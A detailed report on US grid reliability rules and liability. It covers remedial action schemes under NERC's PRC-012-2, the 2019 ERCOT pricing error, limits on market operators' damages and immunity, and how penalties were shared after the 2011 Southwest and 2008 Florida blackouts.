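Until the owner fixes the scheme, the reliability coordinator or transmission operator can restrict how the grid runs. For instance, either could limit the station to 500 MW, and the owner would lose 300 MW of sales whenever the station could otherwise run at full output. NERC expects the threat of such restrictions to make owners act quickly.

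PRC-012-2 requires the owner to explain and correct unwanted operations, but an unwanted operation is not itself a breach of the standard. The owner becomes liable to a penalty if it fails to explain and correct one. An analysis up to ten days late is a breach of "lower" severity, while one more than thirty days late is "severe". Failing to carry out a corrective plan is also severe.

An owner can also violate the standard when the scheme works perfectly. If the owner adds the logic for the third line without approval, that is a violation even if the scheme correctly trips the generator the next day, and its only severity level is "severe". Missing a functional test is also a violation, and testing is the only one of the nine requirements to which NERC assigns a "high" risk factor.

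The weak point is that the owner has a large part in judging its own scheme. This standard requires it to send the coordinator the results of an analysis only if they show a deficiency. If it concludes that the scheme worked as designed, it keeps the records for a future audit. An owner that misunderstands an event could therefore leave a fault in place for years. This is less likely when several companies own a scheme, because each must take part in the analysis.

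### Retirement, and the case for more schemes

If the utility builds another 500 MW line between the station and the city, the grid may no longer need the scheme. Before switching it off, the owner still has to give the coordinator its studies, its reasons and a date, and obtain approval, because other companies may have planned their networks on the assumption that the scheme would operate.

A remedial action scheme at Artificial Island, a group of nuclear plants in New Jersey, had helped keep the generators stable since 1987. In 2013 PJM began looking for a way to eliminate the complexity the scheme caused, and in 2015 it recommended $275 million of transmission upgrades. The main new line opened in 2020, but the scheme was modified, not removed, according to *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity*, a presentation to FERC staff by Levitt, Thomas and colleagues (2026).

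Levitt and colleagues, who are consultants, nevertheless want grid operators to use more of these schemes. New power stations and large electricity users, such as data centres, often have to wait for new transmission lines. Suppose a customer needs 1,000 MW and each line can carry 500 MW. Conventional planning calls for three lines, so that two remain if one fails. Two lines are enough if a scheme disconnects half the customer's demand when a line fails.

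The saving is larger when planners allow for maintenance. The conventional approach needs four lines to keep supplying the customer if one fails while another is out for repairs. A scheme reduces this to three and has to be ready only during the maintenance season. The customer could instead agree to halve its demand for those weeks, but that cut would be certain, whereas a scheme makes it only if another line fails.

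The best evidence for the proposal comes from California, where the grid operator found that remedial action schemes had enabled 21,000 MW of new renewable generation to connect. This shows that the schemes help plants connect, but it doesn't measure how often they operate wrongly or how much work they create for operators. Levitt and colleagues acknowledge that wider use may require more staff and better tools, and they recommend keeping schemes in separate areas so that they do not interact. The number of pairs to check for possible interactions grows quickly, from 45 with ten schemes to 190 with twenty.

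Regional planning rules differ widely. Texas accepts a scheme as a solution only if the problem is expected to last less than five years. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, allows long-term schemes but caps them at 200 MW of demand and 600 MW of generation. PJM does not let planners rely on a scheme that disconnects customers. In June 2026, FERC ordered the country's regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. The operators must address, among other subjects, alternative transmission technologies and new services for customers with flexible demand, which may give supporters of these schemes a chance to argue for them.

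A data centre company does not become a RAS-entity under PRC-012-2 merely because a remedial action scheme can disconnect it, so the duties would fall on the utility that owns the controller. Some sites with their own generators already use an automatic relay to limit how much power they draw from the grid. Levitt and colleagues note that people often call this device "simply" a relay, because it monitors and controls private equipment. If it falls outside NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme, PRC-012-2 does not require anyone to approve it before use.

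## Automatic market dispatch: duties under the tariff and limits on damages

Dispatch software sets prices and output every five minutes, so an error can cost people millions of dollars without anyone losing power. NERC's standards protect the grid but not buyers' money, so the market's own rules largely determine who bears the loss.

In much of the US, a single organisation runs both the transmission network and the wholesale electricity market. FERC calls these market operators RTOs or ISOs, and many are non-profit. Each works under a tariff, a FERC-approved rulebook that binds the operator and everyone who trades in its market. Under the "filed rate doctrine", the operator must charge what its tariff provides and cannot change the terms afterwards, even to fix an unfair result.

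The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a separate grid and market for most of Texas. NERC's standards apply there too, but the state's Public Utility Commission approves the market rules, which ERCOT calls protocols.

### From calculation to generator

Suppose the software expects demand of 1,050 MW in five minutes. Plant A has offered 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B has offered 600 MW at $40. The cheapest mix would be 600 MW from A and 450 MW from B. But the line from plant A can carry only 550 MW, so the software sets A's target at 550 MW and B's at 500 MW. It sends both targets electronically, and plant B starts to raise its output.

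The market operator answers for the dispatch software. It must run the calculation that the tariff describes and correct any errors in the program. If the market operator is also the balancing authority, as it often is, it also answers for the area control error (ACE).

Plant owners answer for data about their plants. In 2019 the power company Calpine agreed to pay $400,000 to settle allegations that it had violated NERC's standards on maintaining batteries and protection systems, as well as a duty to report generator outages under the tariff of CAISO, California's market operator, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Calpine Corp Settles FERC Investigation of Battery Testing and Outage Issues* (2019). Calpine neither admitted nor denied the violations.

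Suppliers of data may also have to improve their checks. According to an order of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, Tenaska Power addressed the risk of assigning grid-support duties to equipment not qualified for them by removing two unqualified sites from its list and installing checks that alert its staff in real time.

Transmission owners are responsible for the ratings of their lines, and the market operator must use those ratings correctly. ISO-NE's *Motion for Extension of Time* describes how New England's market operator uses line ratings in its day-ahead and real-time markets. If the owner of plant A's line mistakenly reported a limit of 450 MW, the software would shift another 100 MW from A to B and add $2,000 an hour to the cost of generation, even though it had worked correctly.

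Plant B's owner is responsible for the plant reaching 500 MW. Tariffs can enforce this duty with charges, but a plant that followed its instructions may still be charged. On 24 June 2025, ISO-NE was short of reserves and held a hydroelectric unit below its full output for six five-minute intervals. ISO-NE had allowed another generator to use the same constrained line. Under the tariff, the hydro unit counted as underperforming, and its owner, Brookfield, faced charges of about $68,000.

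This was a manual decision, but a faulty automatic target could put an owner in the same position. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants ISO-NE Waiver in Capacity Scarcity Penalty Case* (2025), ISO-NE itself asked FERC for permission to refund the money, and FERC granted it. Commissioner Lindsay See dissented because the tariff ruled out correcting errors of this kind. She accepted that refusing the refund would be inequitable but thought FERC had no power to allow it.

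### Is a dispatch target an "Operating Instruction"?

NERC has communication rules for Operating Instructions. SnoPUD's *Communications*, a Washington State utility's guide for its staff, quotes the full definition, which FERC addressed in a 2015 rule. An Operating Instruction is "a command by operating personnel" responsible for running the grid in real time, and its purpose is to change or preserve the state or output of equipment.

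Plant B's target is meant to change its output, but no person gave the command. An automatic target is therefore not an Operating Instruction under the plain wording of the definition. The drafting history supports this reading. A 2012 version in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* required the command to come from a system operator. NERC later changed the wording to "operating personnel", which still means people.

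One could instead treat each dispatch target as a written command from the system operators, since they supervise the dispatch software and can override it. This would make little difference to how they communicate. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* requires operators to use English for oral and written instructions unless the parties agree otherwise. But its best-known rule, that the receiver repeats the instruction and the sender confirms it, covers only spoken instructions from one person to another. That rule guards against mishearing, whereas an electronic target is more likely to be wrong because of bad data or faulty software.

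The definition matters more when a plant cannot comply. Under another standard, a generator operator must tell its reliability coordinator if it cannot carry out the coordinator's Operating Instruction, and NERC expects it to keep evidence such as logs or voice recordings. If an automatic target is not an Operating Instruction, this duty does not apply, and the plant's obligation to follow the target comes from the tariff. If a system operator phones plant B and orders it to stay at 450 MW, the order clearly meets the definition and falls under the repeat-back rule.

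### The false zeros of May 2019

On 30 May 2019, an information technology employee at Calpine accidentally caused an error in the data the company was sending to ERCOT. The error made about 4,000 MW of running generators appear to be offline, according to Sixel (2019), in *Calpine admits error that sent power prices soaring*. ERCOT filtered out impossible readings, such as negative output, but the data showed Calpine's generators at zero, which is a normal reading for a generator that is switched off.

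According to ERCOT's *May 30, 2019 Pricing Event* (2019), the software then calculated that there was far too little generation to meet demand, because Calpine's plants seemed to be gone. At 2:50 pm the price jumped to the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. System operators noticed that Calpine's data did not match what was happening on the grid, and they ran the dispatch software manually at 2:52, three minutes before the next automatic run. By then the readings were correct, and prices fell.

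But ERCOT settles payments in 15-minute intervals. The brief spike raised the average price for the interval to $1,400 per MWh, compared with $41 in the interval before. A company buying 100 MW at the market price would have paid about $35,000 for those 15 minutes instead of about $1,000.

Calpine admitted the error and asked ERCOT to recalculate the price, which would in effect have made generators pay refunds. ERCOT refused. Aspire Commodities, a trading firm that had lost money on a futures contract, took the dispute to the Texas commission.

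The protocols required ERCOT to correct prices if a "market solution", the result of the dispatch calculation, was invalid, and listed incorrect input data as a possible cause. Aspire Commodities argued that a solution based on false data was invalid. ERCOT's *Reply to Aspire's Exceptions* (2020) pointed out that under the protocols bad data "may" make a solution invalid, and argued that this left the decision to ERCOT. It added that ERCOT had long declined to correct prices for errors in data from outside ERCOT.

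An administrative law judge recommended in August 2020 that the commission decide in ERCOT's favour. The commission's staff agreed in *Commission Staff's Reply to Aspire Commodities, LLC's Exceptions* (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2020), arguing that the rule was ambiguous and ERCOT's reading was consistent with it. Aspire's reading was also reasonable, because the rule did not distinguish between ERCOT's data and anyone else's.

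Aspire put the total cost to buyers at more than $18 million. Calpine's spokesman called this "way off", and ERCOT also disputed it but offered no other figure, according to BloombergQuint's *Blunder That Sent Power Prices Surging 24,000% Ends Up on Bills*. The estimate is about what the price rise would have cost if buyers had together bought 53,000 MW at the market price. Companies that had fixed their prices in advance would have paid less, so the real losses were probably smaller.

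Griddy, a company that sold electricity to households at wholesale prices, covered its customers' share, which it estimated at nearly $3 each. Generators, including Calpine, kept the extra income. Calpine said it had not calculated how much it had made from its mistake.

ERCOT acted differently when the fault was its own. After a software error affected day-ahead prices for eight days in September 2019, its board approved a correction that December, and ERCOT reran the calculation. The trading company DC Energy then objected, in its *Complaint and Appeal of the Decision of ERCOT* (2020), that the correction had charged it more than the maximum it had bid.

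DC Energy's complaint supports ERCOT's argument that changing prices afterwards makes trading less certain and creates new losers. But that argument calls for caution about every correction, including corrections of ERCOT's own errors, and a buyer pays the same false price whichever company made the mistake.

### Limits on damages

The tariff also limits the compensation a buyer can get from a market operator. The services tariff of NYISO, New York's market operator, rules out damages of any kind unless the operator is "found liable for gross negligence or intentional misconduct". Under a 2010 version of the clause, NYISO did not have to pay for indirect losses even in those cases. In a comparison of North American operators, Ontario's market operator, IESO (2021), reproduces a similar clause from PJM's tariff.

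Ordinary negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Gross negligence is a much more serious failure, although its exact definition varies by state. An engineer who overlooked a coding error probably committed ordinary negligence at most. If managers knew that an update miscalculated line limits and installed it anyway, a court might find gross negligence.

These limits are older than the markets. *Liability of RTOs* (2002), an Energy Law Journal article, describes how states had long protected transmission line owners. A typical state tariff barred claims for economic losses, as opposed to physical injury.

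Market operators have had less protection in the past. From August 2002, MISO was liable for ordinary negligence, but only for direct damages (FERC, 2005). MISO and a transmission company then proposed raising the threshold to gross negligence. According to NYISO's *Summary of Recent FERC Orders Re OATT Liability Limitation Provision*, the main issue was whether this would give them too much protection. FERC conditionally accepted the proposal in February 2005.

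### ERCOT's immunity from suit

ERCOT has stronger protection than a tariff clause. On 23 June 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled in two cases that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which prevents people from suing a state without its consent.

CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, sued over the winter storm of February 2021. During the storm, the Texas commission directed ERCOT to set the price at $9,000 to reflect the shortage of power. ERCOT kept the price there for 32 hours after it stopped ordering power cuts, and CPS said this led to $16 billion in overcharges across the market. In the other case, the investors behind Panda Power sought more than $2 billion, saying they had built three power plants because of misleading ERCOT forecasts. Neither case involved a fault in automatic dispatch, but the ruling applies to everything ERCOT does as the grid's operator.

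In *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas*, all nine justices agreed that the disputes had to go to the Texas commission first, but they split five to four on whether ERCOT had immunity. Chief Justice Hecht, writing for the majority, treated ERCOT as an arm of the state because the commission controls its budget, rules and operations. He also reasoned that the public would end up paying any damages. ERCOT is funded by a fee that must closely match its budget, so it would have to raise the fee to pay a judgment, and consumers would pay more for electricity.

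Boyd and Devine, dissenting in *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas*, argued that ERCOT was a purely private corporation that no statute had made part of the government. They warned that immunity leaves injured people to bear the losses from the government's mistakes, and urged the legislature to correct the ruling.

*ERCOT can’t be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (The Texas Tribune, 2023) reported that the ruling was likely to free ERCOT from lawsuits by thousands of Texans over deaths, injuries and damage after the storm. A tariff clause like New York's would still have allowed claims for gross negligence, but immunity blocks those too. It does not block claims under the state constitution.

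ERCOT must still answer to the Texas commission, which can penalise it or remove it as the grid's operator. Companies can challenge ERCOT's decisions through its own dispute process, then at the commission, and finally in court. Moore (2026) calculates in *Texas Courts Constrain Any Appeal of ERCOT Board Action* that the first step alone can take 105 days. A new market rule may take effect before that step ends.

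### Who pays a non-profit's penalty?

Limits on damages do not protect a market operator from penalties for breaking NERC's standards. CAISO, for example, paid a penalty over the 2011 Southwest blackout. But a non-profit operator has no shareholders to bear the cost, and its income comes from its customers.

In April 2007 MISO asked FERC to let it recover any future penalty from whichever customers it considered responsible or, if it could not identify them, from all its customers. FERC rejected the plan and held a conference on the problem. FERC's *Order Providing Guidance on Recovery of Reliability Penalty Costs* (2008) did not exempt non-profit operators from penalties or let them pass the cost on to customers automatically, because either would weaken their reason to comply. An operator must apply to FERC each time it wants to recover a penalty.

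The operator can ask to charge the penalty to a company that contributed to the breach, such as a utility that carried out a task for the operator. That company must have had notice beforehand, through a contract or the tariff, that it might have to pay. The company must also learn during the investigation that the operator thinks it may be responsible. FERC did not want operators running their own investigations after NERC's had ended.

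The operator can instead ask to spread the cost of the penalty among all its members or customers. FERC then considers how good the operator's compliance programme was, whether the breach was intentional or grossly negligent, and whether managers were involved. It also considers whether the operator can afford the penalty and whether its plan for sharing the cost is fair. FERC suggested making bonuses for the operator's managers depend on avoiding penalties, so that someone there would lose money even if customers paid the fine.

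Several operators objected that they could be penalised for someone else's mistake. NERC answered that a registered entity is liable for its own functions, even if an unregistered company caused the breach. NERC cannot fine that company, but can register it and require it to correct the problem.

New York's tariff later included a version of this approach. NYISO can seek to recover penalty costs from customers and other market participants, including transmission owners, unless it was grossly negligent or committed intentional misconduct. If NYISO makes a lesser mistake, customers could have to pay the penalty as well as bear their own losses.

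### The case for and against the limits

The best argument for limiting damages is the size of the possible claims. A dispatch error can affect every buyer in a market at once, and a non-profit market operator with little capital could not pay billions of dollars. If it raised its fees to cover the claims, many of the people receiving compensation would also be helping to fund that compensation.

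This argument is weaker when an error harms only a few people. ERCOT's region has about 26 million electricity customers. If they shared a factory's $1 million loss equally, each would pay about four cents. Without compensation, the factory bears the whole loss, even though it could not have prevented the error.

Limits on damages may also make operators less careful. FERC took this risk seriously when it considered penalties, reasoning that managers of a non-profit can respond to financial pressure if their own pay depends on the result. The same reasoning applies to damages. MISO was liable for ordinary negligence for only about two and a half years, too short a period to test whether limits have this effect.

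Refunds, as well as damages, can remedy a pricing error. When buyers overpay because of a false price, most of the excess goes to generators and traders, so a market operator can recalculate the price and move the money back without using its own capital. The case for limiting damages therefore does not rule out refunds, though refunds do make prices less certain.

If a tariff doesn't provide for refunds in advance, the filed rate doctrine may prevent them. In March 2026, after several requests for waivers in New England, FERC opened a case against ISO-NE's tariff. RTO Insider's *FERC Opens Show Cause Proceeding ISO-NE Improper Payments* reports that the tariff appeared unjust because it gave ISO-NE no way to return money it had charged by mistake.

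## The 2011 Southwest blackout: an automatic scheme nobody had studied

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a blackout spread across parts of Southern California, Arizona and Baja California, Mexico. About 2.7 million customers lost power, some for 12 hours. Utilities generally count each meter as one customer, so the number of people affected was higher, at more than five million.

Near the end of the chain of failures, an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear power station worked as designed and cut San Diego off from the Los Angeles area. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) for Southern California Edison, which owned the scheme, grid conditions had never before reached the level that triggered it, and Edison had never studied how it would affect the grid's reliability. FERC issued six orders with that title, one for each organisation that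 settled with FERC and NERC over the blackout.

### From a skipped step to a blackout

San Diego imported much of its power by two main routes. One came from the east, along the Hassayampa–North Gila line, which Arizona Public Service operated. The other, Path 44, was a set of five lines running south from San Onofre. A weaker network between the two belonged to the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in the desert, and the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency. If one route failed, its power would shift instantly to the others.

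It was 115°F in Imperial's territory, but the summer peak was supposed to be over, and some power stations and lines were out for maintenance. At the North Gila substation, an Arizona Public Service technician was isolating a bank of capacitors, which help a long line carry more power. The technician had done this kind of job about a dozen times and had a written list of steps. While arranging help for a later step, the technician wrote the time of step 6 beside step 8 and then went on to step 9, skipping step 8, which would have given the current a path around the capacitors. Without that path, opening the next switch drew an electric arc, which caused a short circuit. Protective relays correctly disconnected the line 43 milliseconds later.

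Losing one line should not have caused a blackout. NERC's standards required companies to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. The same line had tripped that July without wider trouble. This time, the flow on Path 44 jumped by 84%.

The San Onofre scheme measured the combined current on the five lines of Path 44. If the current stayed above 8,000 amps, the scheme would open all five.

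| Time (pm) | What tripped | Current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line | 5,900 amps |
| 3:28:16 | Imperial's two Coachella Valley transformers | 6,600 |
| 3:32:10 | Imperial's Ramon transformer | About 7,200, after a brief peak of 7,800 |
| 3:35:40 to 3:37:41 | Several transformers and a power plant, mostly around Yuma, Arizona | 7,800 |
| 3:37:55 | Imperial's El Centro–Pilot Knob line | 8,400 |
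| 3:37:58 | Generators in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 3:38:02 | The S Line between Imperial and San Diego | 8,700 |
| 3:38:21 | All five lines of Path 44 | None |

Imperial had set the relays on its two Coachella Valley transformers to trip at 127% of the normal rating. Losing the Arizona line pushed both transformers to 130%, and they tripped within 40 seconds. The Ramon transformer lasted about four minutes longer because its relay was mistakenly set at 207% instead of the 120% Imperial had intended.

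A second automatic scheme then made matters worse. It was meant to protect a transformer at El Centro from overload when too much power flowed from San Diego's network into Imperial's along the S Line. It first tripped 432 MW of generation in Mexico that was helping to supply the area, so even more power had to flow down Path 44. Four seconds later it tripped the S Line, although the transformer was carrying only 38% of its normal rating.

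FERC and NERC's investigators later simulated the event without the generator trips. If the S Line scheme had tripped only the line, the current on Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 amps, and the San Onofre scheme might never have acted.

When the scheme did act, it left San Diego, Baja California and the Yuma area isolated with far too little generation. Frequency fell so fast that automatic equipment disconnected customers in blocks to reduce demand. San Diego's equipment cut off about 3,080 MW, but generators were also tripping on low frequency, and the whole isolated area was dark within 17 seconds. At San Onofre, the sudden separation made the turbines speed up, and their control systems shut down both nuclear units, although the units were still connected to the Los Angeles side.

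### A "safety net" outside the definition

The San Onofre scheme met NERC's definition of a special protection system, an older name for a remedial action scheme, because it deliberately changed the layout of the grid and did not just isolate faulty equipment. But the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) used a narrower definition, which left out several kinds of scheme. At the time, WECC was both the regional entity that enforced NERC's standards in the West and the reliability coordinator for the whole western grid.

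One of the kinds it left out was the "safety net", a scheme for severe and unlikely events beyond those that planners normally consider. Edison had classified the San Onofre scheme as a safety net, believed it did not have to study the scheme, and did not submit it to WECC's review committee. WECC had put the S Line scheme in another excluded category, for local protection, so nobody periodically reassessed it either. The original reasons for the S Line scheme had largely disappeared, because Imperial had added a transformer at El Centro and San Diego's utility had changed its equipment elsewhere.

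WECC's guideline provided for reviewing a safety net if its unintended operation would cause cascading outages or break other performance rules. This was nearly useless for a scheme like San Onofre's, because someone would have had to study the scheme to find out whether it met that condition.

The investigators simulated what would happen if the scheme operated by mistake on a normal day, with no lines out and no overloads. They found that voltage could collapse and black out San Diego once demand there exceeded about 3,500 MW. Demand was above that level for 851 hours in 2010, roughly a tenth of the year. So a faulty sensor might have blacked out the city even if no technician in Arizona had skipped a step.

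The scheme does not seem to have kept the power on for anyone else on 8 September, either. When the investigators simulated that afternoon without it, Imperial's network still collapsed, but San Diego kept its power and the lines around San Onofre had only minor overloads. This result is only simulated, but the model had first closely reproduced the recorded sequence of failures, including the flows on Path 44. San Diego and Baja California accounted for about 2.5 million of the 2.7 million customers who lost power.

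WECC widened its definition on 1 October 2011, less than a month after the blackout. An owner now has to get a remedial action scheme approved before putting it into service.

### How long the operators had

The scheme acted 26 seconds after the current passed 8,000 amps, too little time for any system operator to understand the problem and bring the current down. But the operators had 10 minutes and 42 seconds from the loss of the Arizona line, which might have been enough if they had known what was coming.

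CAISO, California's market operator, also monitored Path 44. Its operators had an alarm for the path's ordinary limit of 2,500 MW, which the flow passed in the first minute. They believed they had 30 minutes to bring it back, but the scheme's trigger of 8,000 amps, equivalent to 3,186 MW, allowed no grace period. According to FERC's 2014 order on CAISO, not all the operators on duty knew about this trigger, and no alarm would have warned them that the scheme was about to act.

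They therefore responded sensibly to the wrong limit. At 3:35 CAISO called on a small power plant that needed 20 minutes to start, and a minute later it called on three more units, the fastest of which needed ten minutes. Deliberately disconnecting some customers in San Diego would have been quicker. San Diego's utility later estimated that it could have cut about 240 MW in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to.

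At the lines' normal voltage, 240 MW corresponds to about 600 amps. The current was 8,700 amps just before the scheme acted, so by this rough estimate the utility would have needed to cut closer to 280 MW. That would have been an unpleasant decision to make quickly, but the resulting blackout would have been very small compared with the one that followed.

A WECC operator called Arizona Public Service promptly after the line tripped, and the utility wrongly said the line would be back within minutes. When a line opens, the voltages at its two ends can move out of step, and reconnecting them when they are too far apart can damage generators. The angle between them had grown from 20 degrees to about 72, and a relay blocked reconnection above 60. The utility's operators could not see the angle. WECC had two operators in each of its two offices to oversee the whole western grid, and one of them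 left other duties to help with phone calls. WECC issued no instructions during the 11 minutes.

The best chance to prevent the blackout came earlier. According to FERC's 2014 order on Imperial, 44 minutes before the line tripped, Imperial's software calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other past its trip point. Imperial's operator had checked the software at the start of the shift but was not watching it when this result appeared, and the software had no audible alarm. In its plan for the day, Imperial had even predicted much of the sequence that would follow if both transformers failed, including the generator trips by the S Line scheme.

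Imperial could have started more local generation in advance. Its practice was to wait until a transformer failed and then start turbines, which took about ten minutes. On most days that summer this would have worked if only one transformer had failed, but it could not work when the other tripped less than a second later.

### Six settlements

FERC and NERC announced a joint inquiry the day after the blackout. Their staff sent about 500 data requests, interviewed people at the control centres, and published a report in May 2012 with 27 recommendations. In the report, the staff explained the blackout but deliberately drew no conclusions about who had broken a standard. FERC's enforcement staff and NERC investigated that separately, and the settlements followed between July 2014 and May 2015.

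| Organisation | Conduct cited by FERC and NERC | Requirements cited | Total penalty | Paid in cash | To be invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | Made no fresh study of the day's conditions; did not coordinate its studies with neighbours or plan properly for losing its line | 4 | $3.25m | $2m | $1.25m |
| Imperial Irrigation District | Relied on invalid daily plans and operating limits; ignored the loss of the Arizona line and the effects of protection systems in longer-term studies | 10 | $12m | $3m | $9m |
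| Southern California Edison | Did not coordinate the San Onofre scheme with the turbine controls there or with San Diego's automatic disconnection of customers | 1 | $0.65m | $0.25m | $0.4m |
| WAPA | Let voltage fall below its limits; had too little equipment to support it | 4 | None | None | None |
| CAISO | Did not monitor how close Path 44 was to triggering the scheme; set an invalid limit for the path; did not prevent one failure from cascading | 3 | $6m | $2m | $4m |
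| WECC | Was unaware of the impact of both automatic schemes; failed to identify critical limits and prevent violations of them | 9 | $16m | $3m | $13m |
| **Total** | | **31** | **$37.9m** | **$10.25m** | **$27.65m** |

All six accepted the facts in their agreements but neither admitted nor denied violating the standards. They also had to correct their practices and report on their progress. The US Treasury and NERC each received half the cash.

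The investments had to go beyond what the standards and the corrections already required. According to a FERC news release (2015), the investments in the earlier settlements included a large battery, equipment to support voltage in vulnerable areas, and extra operators for the reliability coordinator. Edison agreed to provide its $400,000 in labour by lending three technical employees for 6,240 hours in total, about a year of full-time work each. It also agreed to pay cash for anything it had not delivered by the end of 2016.

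The penalties are much closer together when only cash is counted. Imperial and WECC each paid $3 million, while Arizona Public Service and CAISO each paid $2 million. Edison still paid far less than the others.

WAPA paid no penalty, very likely because it is part of the US Department of Energy. Its monitoring software had stopped working before the Arizona line tripped, and WAPA did not tell WECC that it needed help. FERC's 2014 order on WAPA cites as many requirements as the order on Arizona Public Service and gives no reason for the absence of a penalty. But that same year, a federal appeals court ruled in the Southwestern case that federal agencies do not have to pay such fines.

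### Why the scheme's owner paid least

Edison's penalty was less than 2% of the total, even though the simulations suggest that San Diego would have kept its power if Edison's scheme had not operated. The penalties were not proportional to each organisation's physical contribution to the blackout.

FERC began with its penalty guidelines, which base the penalty partly on the size of the outage. This outage was in the highest range FERC mentions, more than 10,000 megawatt-hours of lost supply. FERC then assigned a share of the base penalty to each of the five organisations that paid, but published neither the base amount nor the shares. Unequal shares could account for most of the differences between the penalties, but would not explain why Edison's share was small.

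Credits for good behaviour explain less, because all five received them for cooperating, avoiding a trial-type hearing and having an effective compliance programme. Edison's seventeen full-time compliance staff no doubt helped it earn the compliance credit, but the other four earned it too.

The penalties match the number of violations more closely. Edison had one violation and paid the least, while Imperial, with ten, and WECC, with nine, paid the most. But more violations did not always mean a larger penalty. CAISO paid nearly twice as much as Arizona Public Service despite having one fewer violation, and WECC paid $4 million more than Imperial, also with one fewer.

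The organisations' records of past violations match the order of the penalties more closely. FERC mentions no earlier violations by Edison. It says Arizona Public Service and CAISO had violated standards before, and Imperial had previously violated some of the same standards. FERC's 2015 order on WECC lists two earlier violations for very similar conduct, one of which involved WECC being unaware of special protection systems in its area. With only five penalties, this could be a coincidence, but FERC says it did consider previous violations.

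I put most weight on how the standards had divided the work. *Order No. 693* had left NERC's proposed standards for reviewing these schemes unenforceable, and Edison had handed its seasonal and daily planning to CAISO under a coordinated functional registration. FERC and NERC cited Edison for failing in its remaining duty to coordinate its protection equipment with other equipment. They cited CAISO for failing to monitor the current that would trigger the scheme, and WECC for not knowing what the scheme would do. Imperial's violations included leaving protection systems out of planning studies.

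 Four organisations therefore answered for some part of the failure to understand automatic equipment, and the owner's penalty was only one piece of that.

There is a reasonable case for this division. If Imperial, CAISO and WECC had planned for the loss of one line, as the standards required, the current on Path 44 would probably never have come near 8,000 amps. But even with good planning, the scheme could have operated by mistake, and only its owner could easily have switched it off. A penalty of $650,000 gives a company of Edison's size little financial reason to study a scheme that has never acted.

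After the blackout, Edison checked all its schemes of this type, changed the settings on some and disabled or removed others. It also agreed to study every existing and planned protection system of the relevant kinds by the end of 2018, including whether each was still necessary.

All these explanations share the weakness that the penalties were negotiated. No court or contested hearing decided how much of the blackout was Edison's fault, so the figures are a poor precedent for dividing blame in another case. The National Law Review's *Agreement with Arizona Public Service Company Suggests More to Come* criticized the first settlement for giving little guidance on how FERC had applied its penalty guidelines or weighed the credits. It also noted that the utility had promised corrections in areas where FERC and NERC alleged no violation, such as long-term planning and voltage control. Edison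 made the same kind of promise in its agreement. The investigators may have found no violation in those areas, or they may have dropped some allegations to reach a deal, in which case the number of violations was also partly negotiated.

Non-profit organisations paid the three largest penalties, $34 million of the $37.9 million total, so some of the people who lost power may well have helped to fund them.

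### The people involved

FERC and NERC penalised no individual in the six settlements. Neither body penalised the Imperial operator who was not watching the software, the WECC operators who issued no instructions or the engineers responsible for the San Onofre scheme. FERC's 2014 order on Arizona Public Service does not even cite the company for the technician's mistake. The company improved its switching procedures afterwards, but the four violations in the order all concern planning and operating limits.

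Edison's agreement states that it creates no obligations for the company's officers or employees beyond those it sets out. It did require a company officer to sign an affidavit every six months confirming that Edison's progress report was true, until the company had finished its corrections and investments.

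## The 2008 Florida blackout: an engineer's act and the company's penalty

In 2008, an engineer in Florida switched off two layers of automatic protection, and about 950,000 customers lost power. The engineer did this on purpose, unlike the Arizona technician who started the 2011 blackout by accidentally skipping a step. The engineer's employer, Florida Power and Light (FPL), agreed to a $25 million penalty. The settlement released FPL's employees, including the engineer, from any claim by FERC or NERC.

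### Thirty-seven minutes without protection

The trouble began with a switch at Flagami, a substation in western Miami. The switch connected a device for controlling voltage. According to the settlement that FERC approved in October 2009, FPL's control room tried to open the switch on 23 and 24 February 2008, and a relay tripped a circuit breaker instead. Staff tagged the switch "emergency use only", and on 26 February FPL sent a field engineer to test it.

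The engineer disabled the primary protection, which would have isolated a fault almost immediately, and its backup. The equipment stayed live without either for about 37 minutes.

The engineer told the load dispatcher, who issued switching orders from the control room, about the primary protection but not the backup. The dispatcher later told investigators he had not understood that any protection was off. The system operator, who supervised the dispatchers, knew nothing about it, and the operator's screens gave no warning.

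A failed indicator had misled the engineer too. It should have shown that the switch was low on the gas it needed to interrupt current safely. The contacts inside the switch had also fused shut. Investigators at the Florida Reliability Coordinating Council, the regional entity for most of the state, thought a working indicator would probably have stopped the job (FRCC, 2008).

At 1:09 pm the dispatcher opened the switch at the engineer's request. An electric arc formed and spread to adjacent equipment, causing a short circuit. Because the local protection was off, relays at other substations had to disconnect the lines feeding Flagami, which took 1.7 seconds. In Arizona in 2011, relays cleared a fault in 43 milliseconds, about forty times faster.

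### How the fault spread

While the fault lasted, voltage around Miami was so low that nearby generators could not deliver their full output. Their turbines kept supplying the same power, so the generators sped up. Frequency in southeast Florida rose to 60.64 Hz, then fell to 59.38 Hz just over a second later. Relays across southern and central Florida began disconnecting customers, mostly at 59.7 Hz, in the first of nine planned steps.

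| | Lost near Flagami | Lost elsewhere in Florida | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2,500 MW | 1,800 MW | 4,300 MW |
| Customer demand | 1,350 MW | 2,300 MW | 3,650 MW |

Both reactors at the Turkey Point nuclear station shut down because of the low voltage, as designed. Six large gas turbines tripped for a less expected reason. As frequency rose, their compressors sped up while their controls cut the fuel, and the mixture became too lean to burn.

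In all, 22 transmission lines opened. Of the customers who lost power, 354,000 bought their electricity from other utilities. Nearly everyone had power again within three hours.

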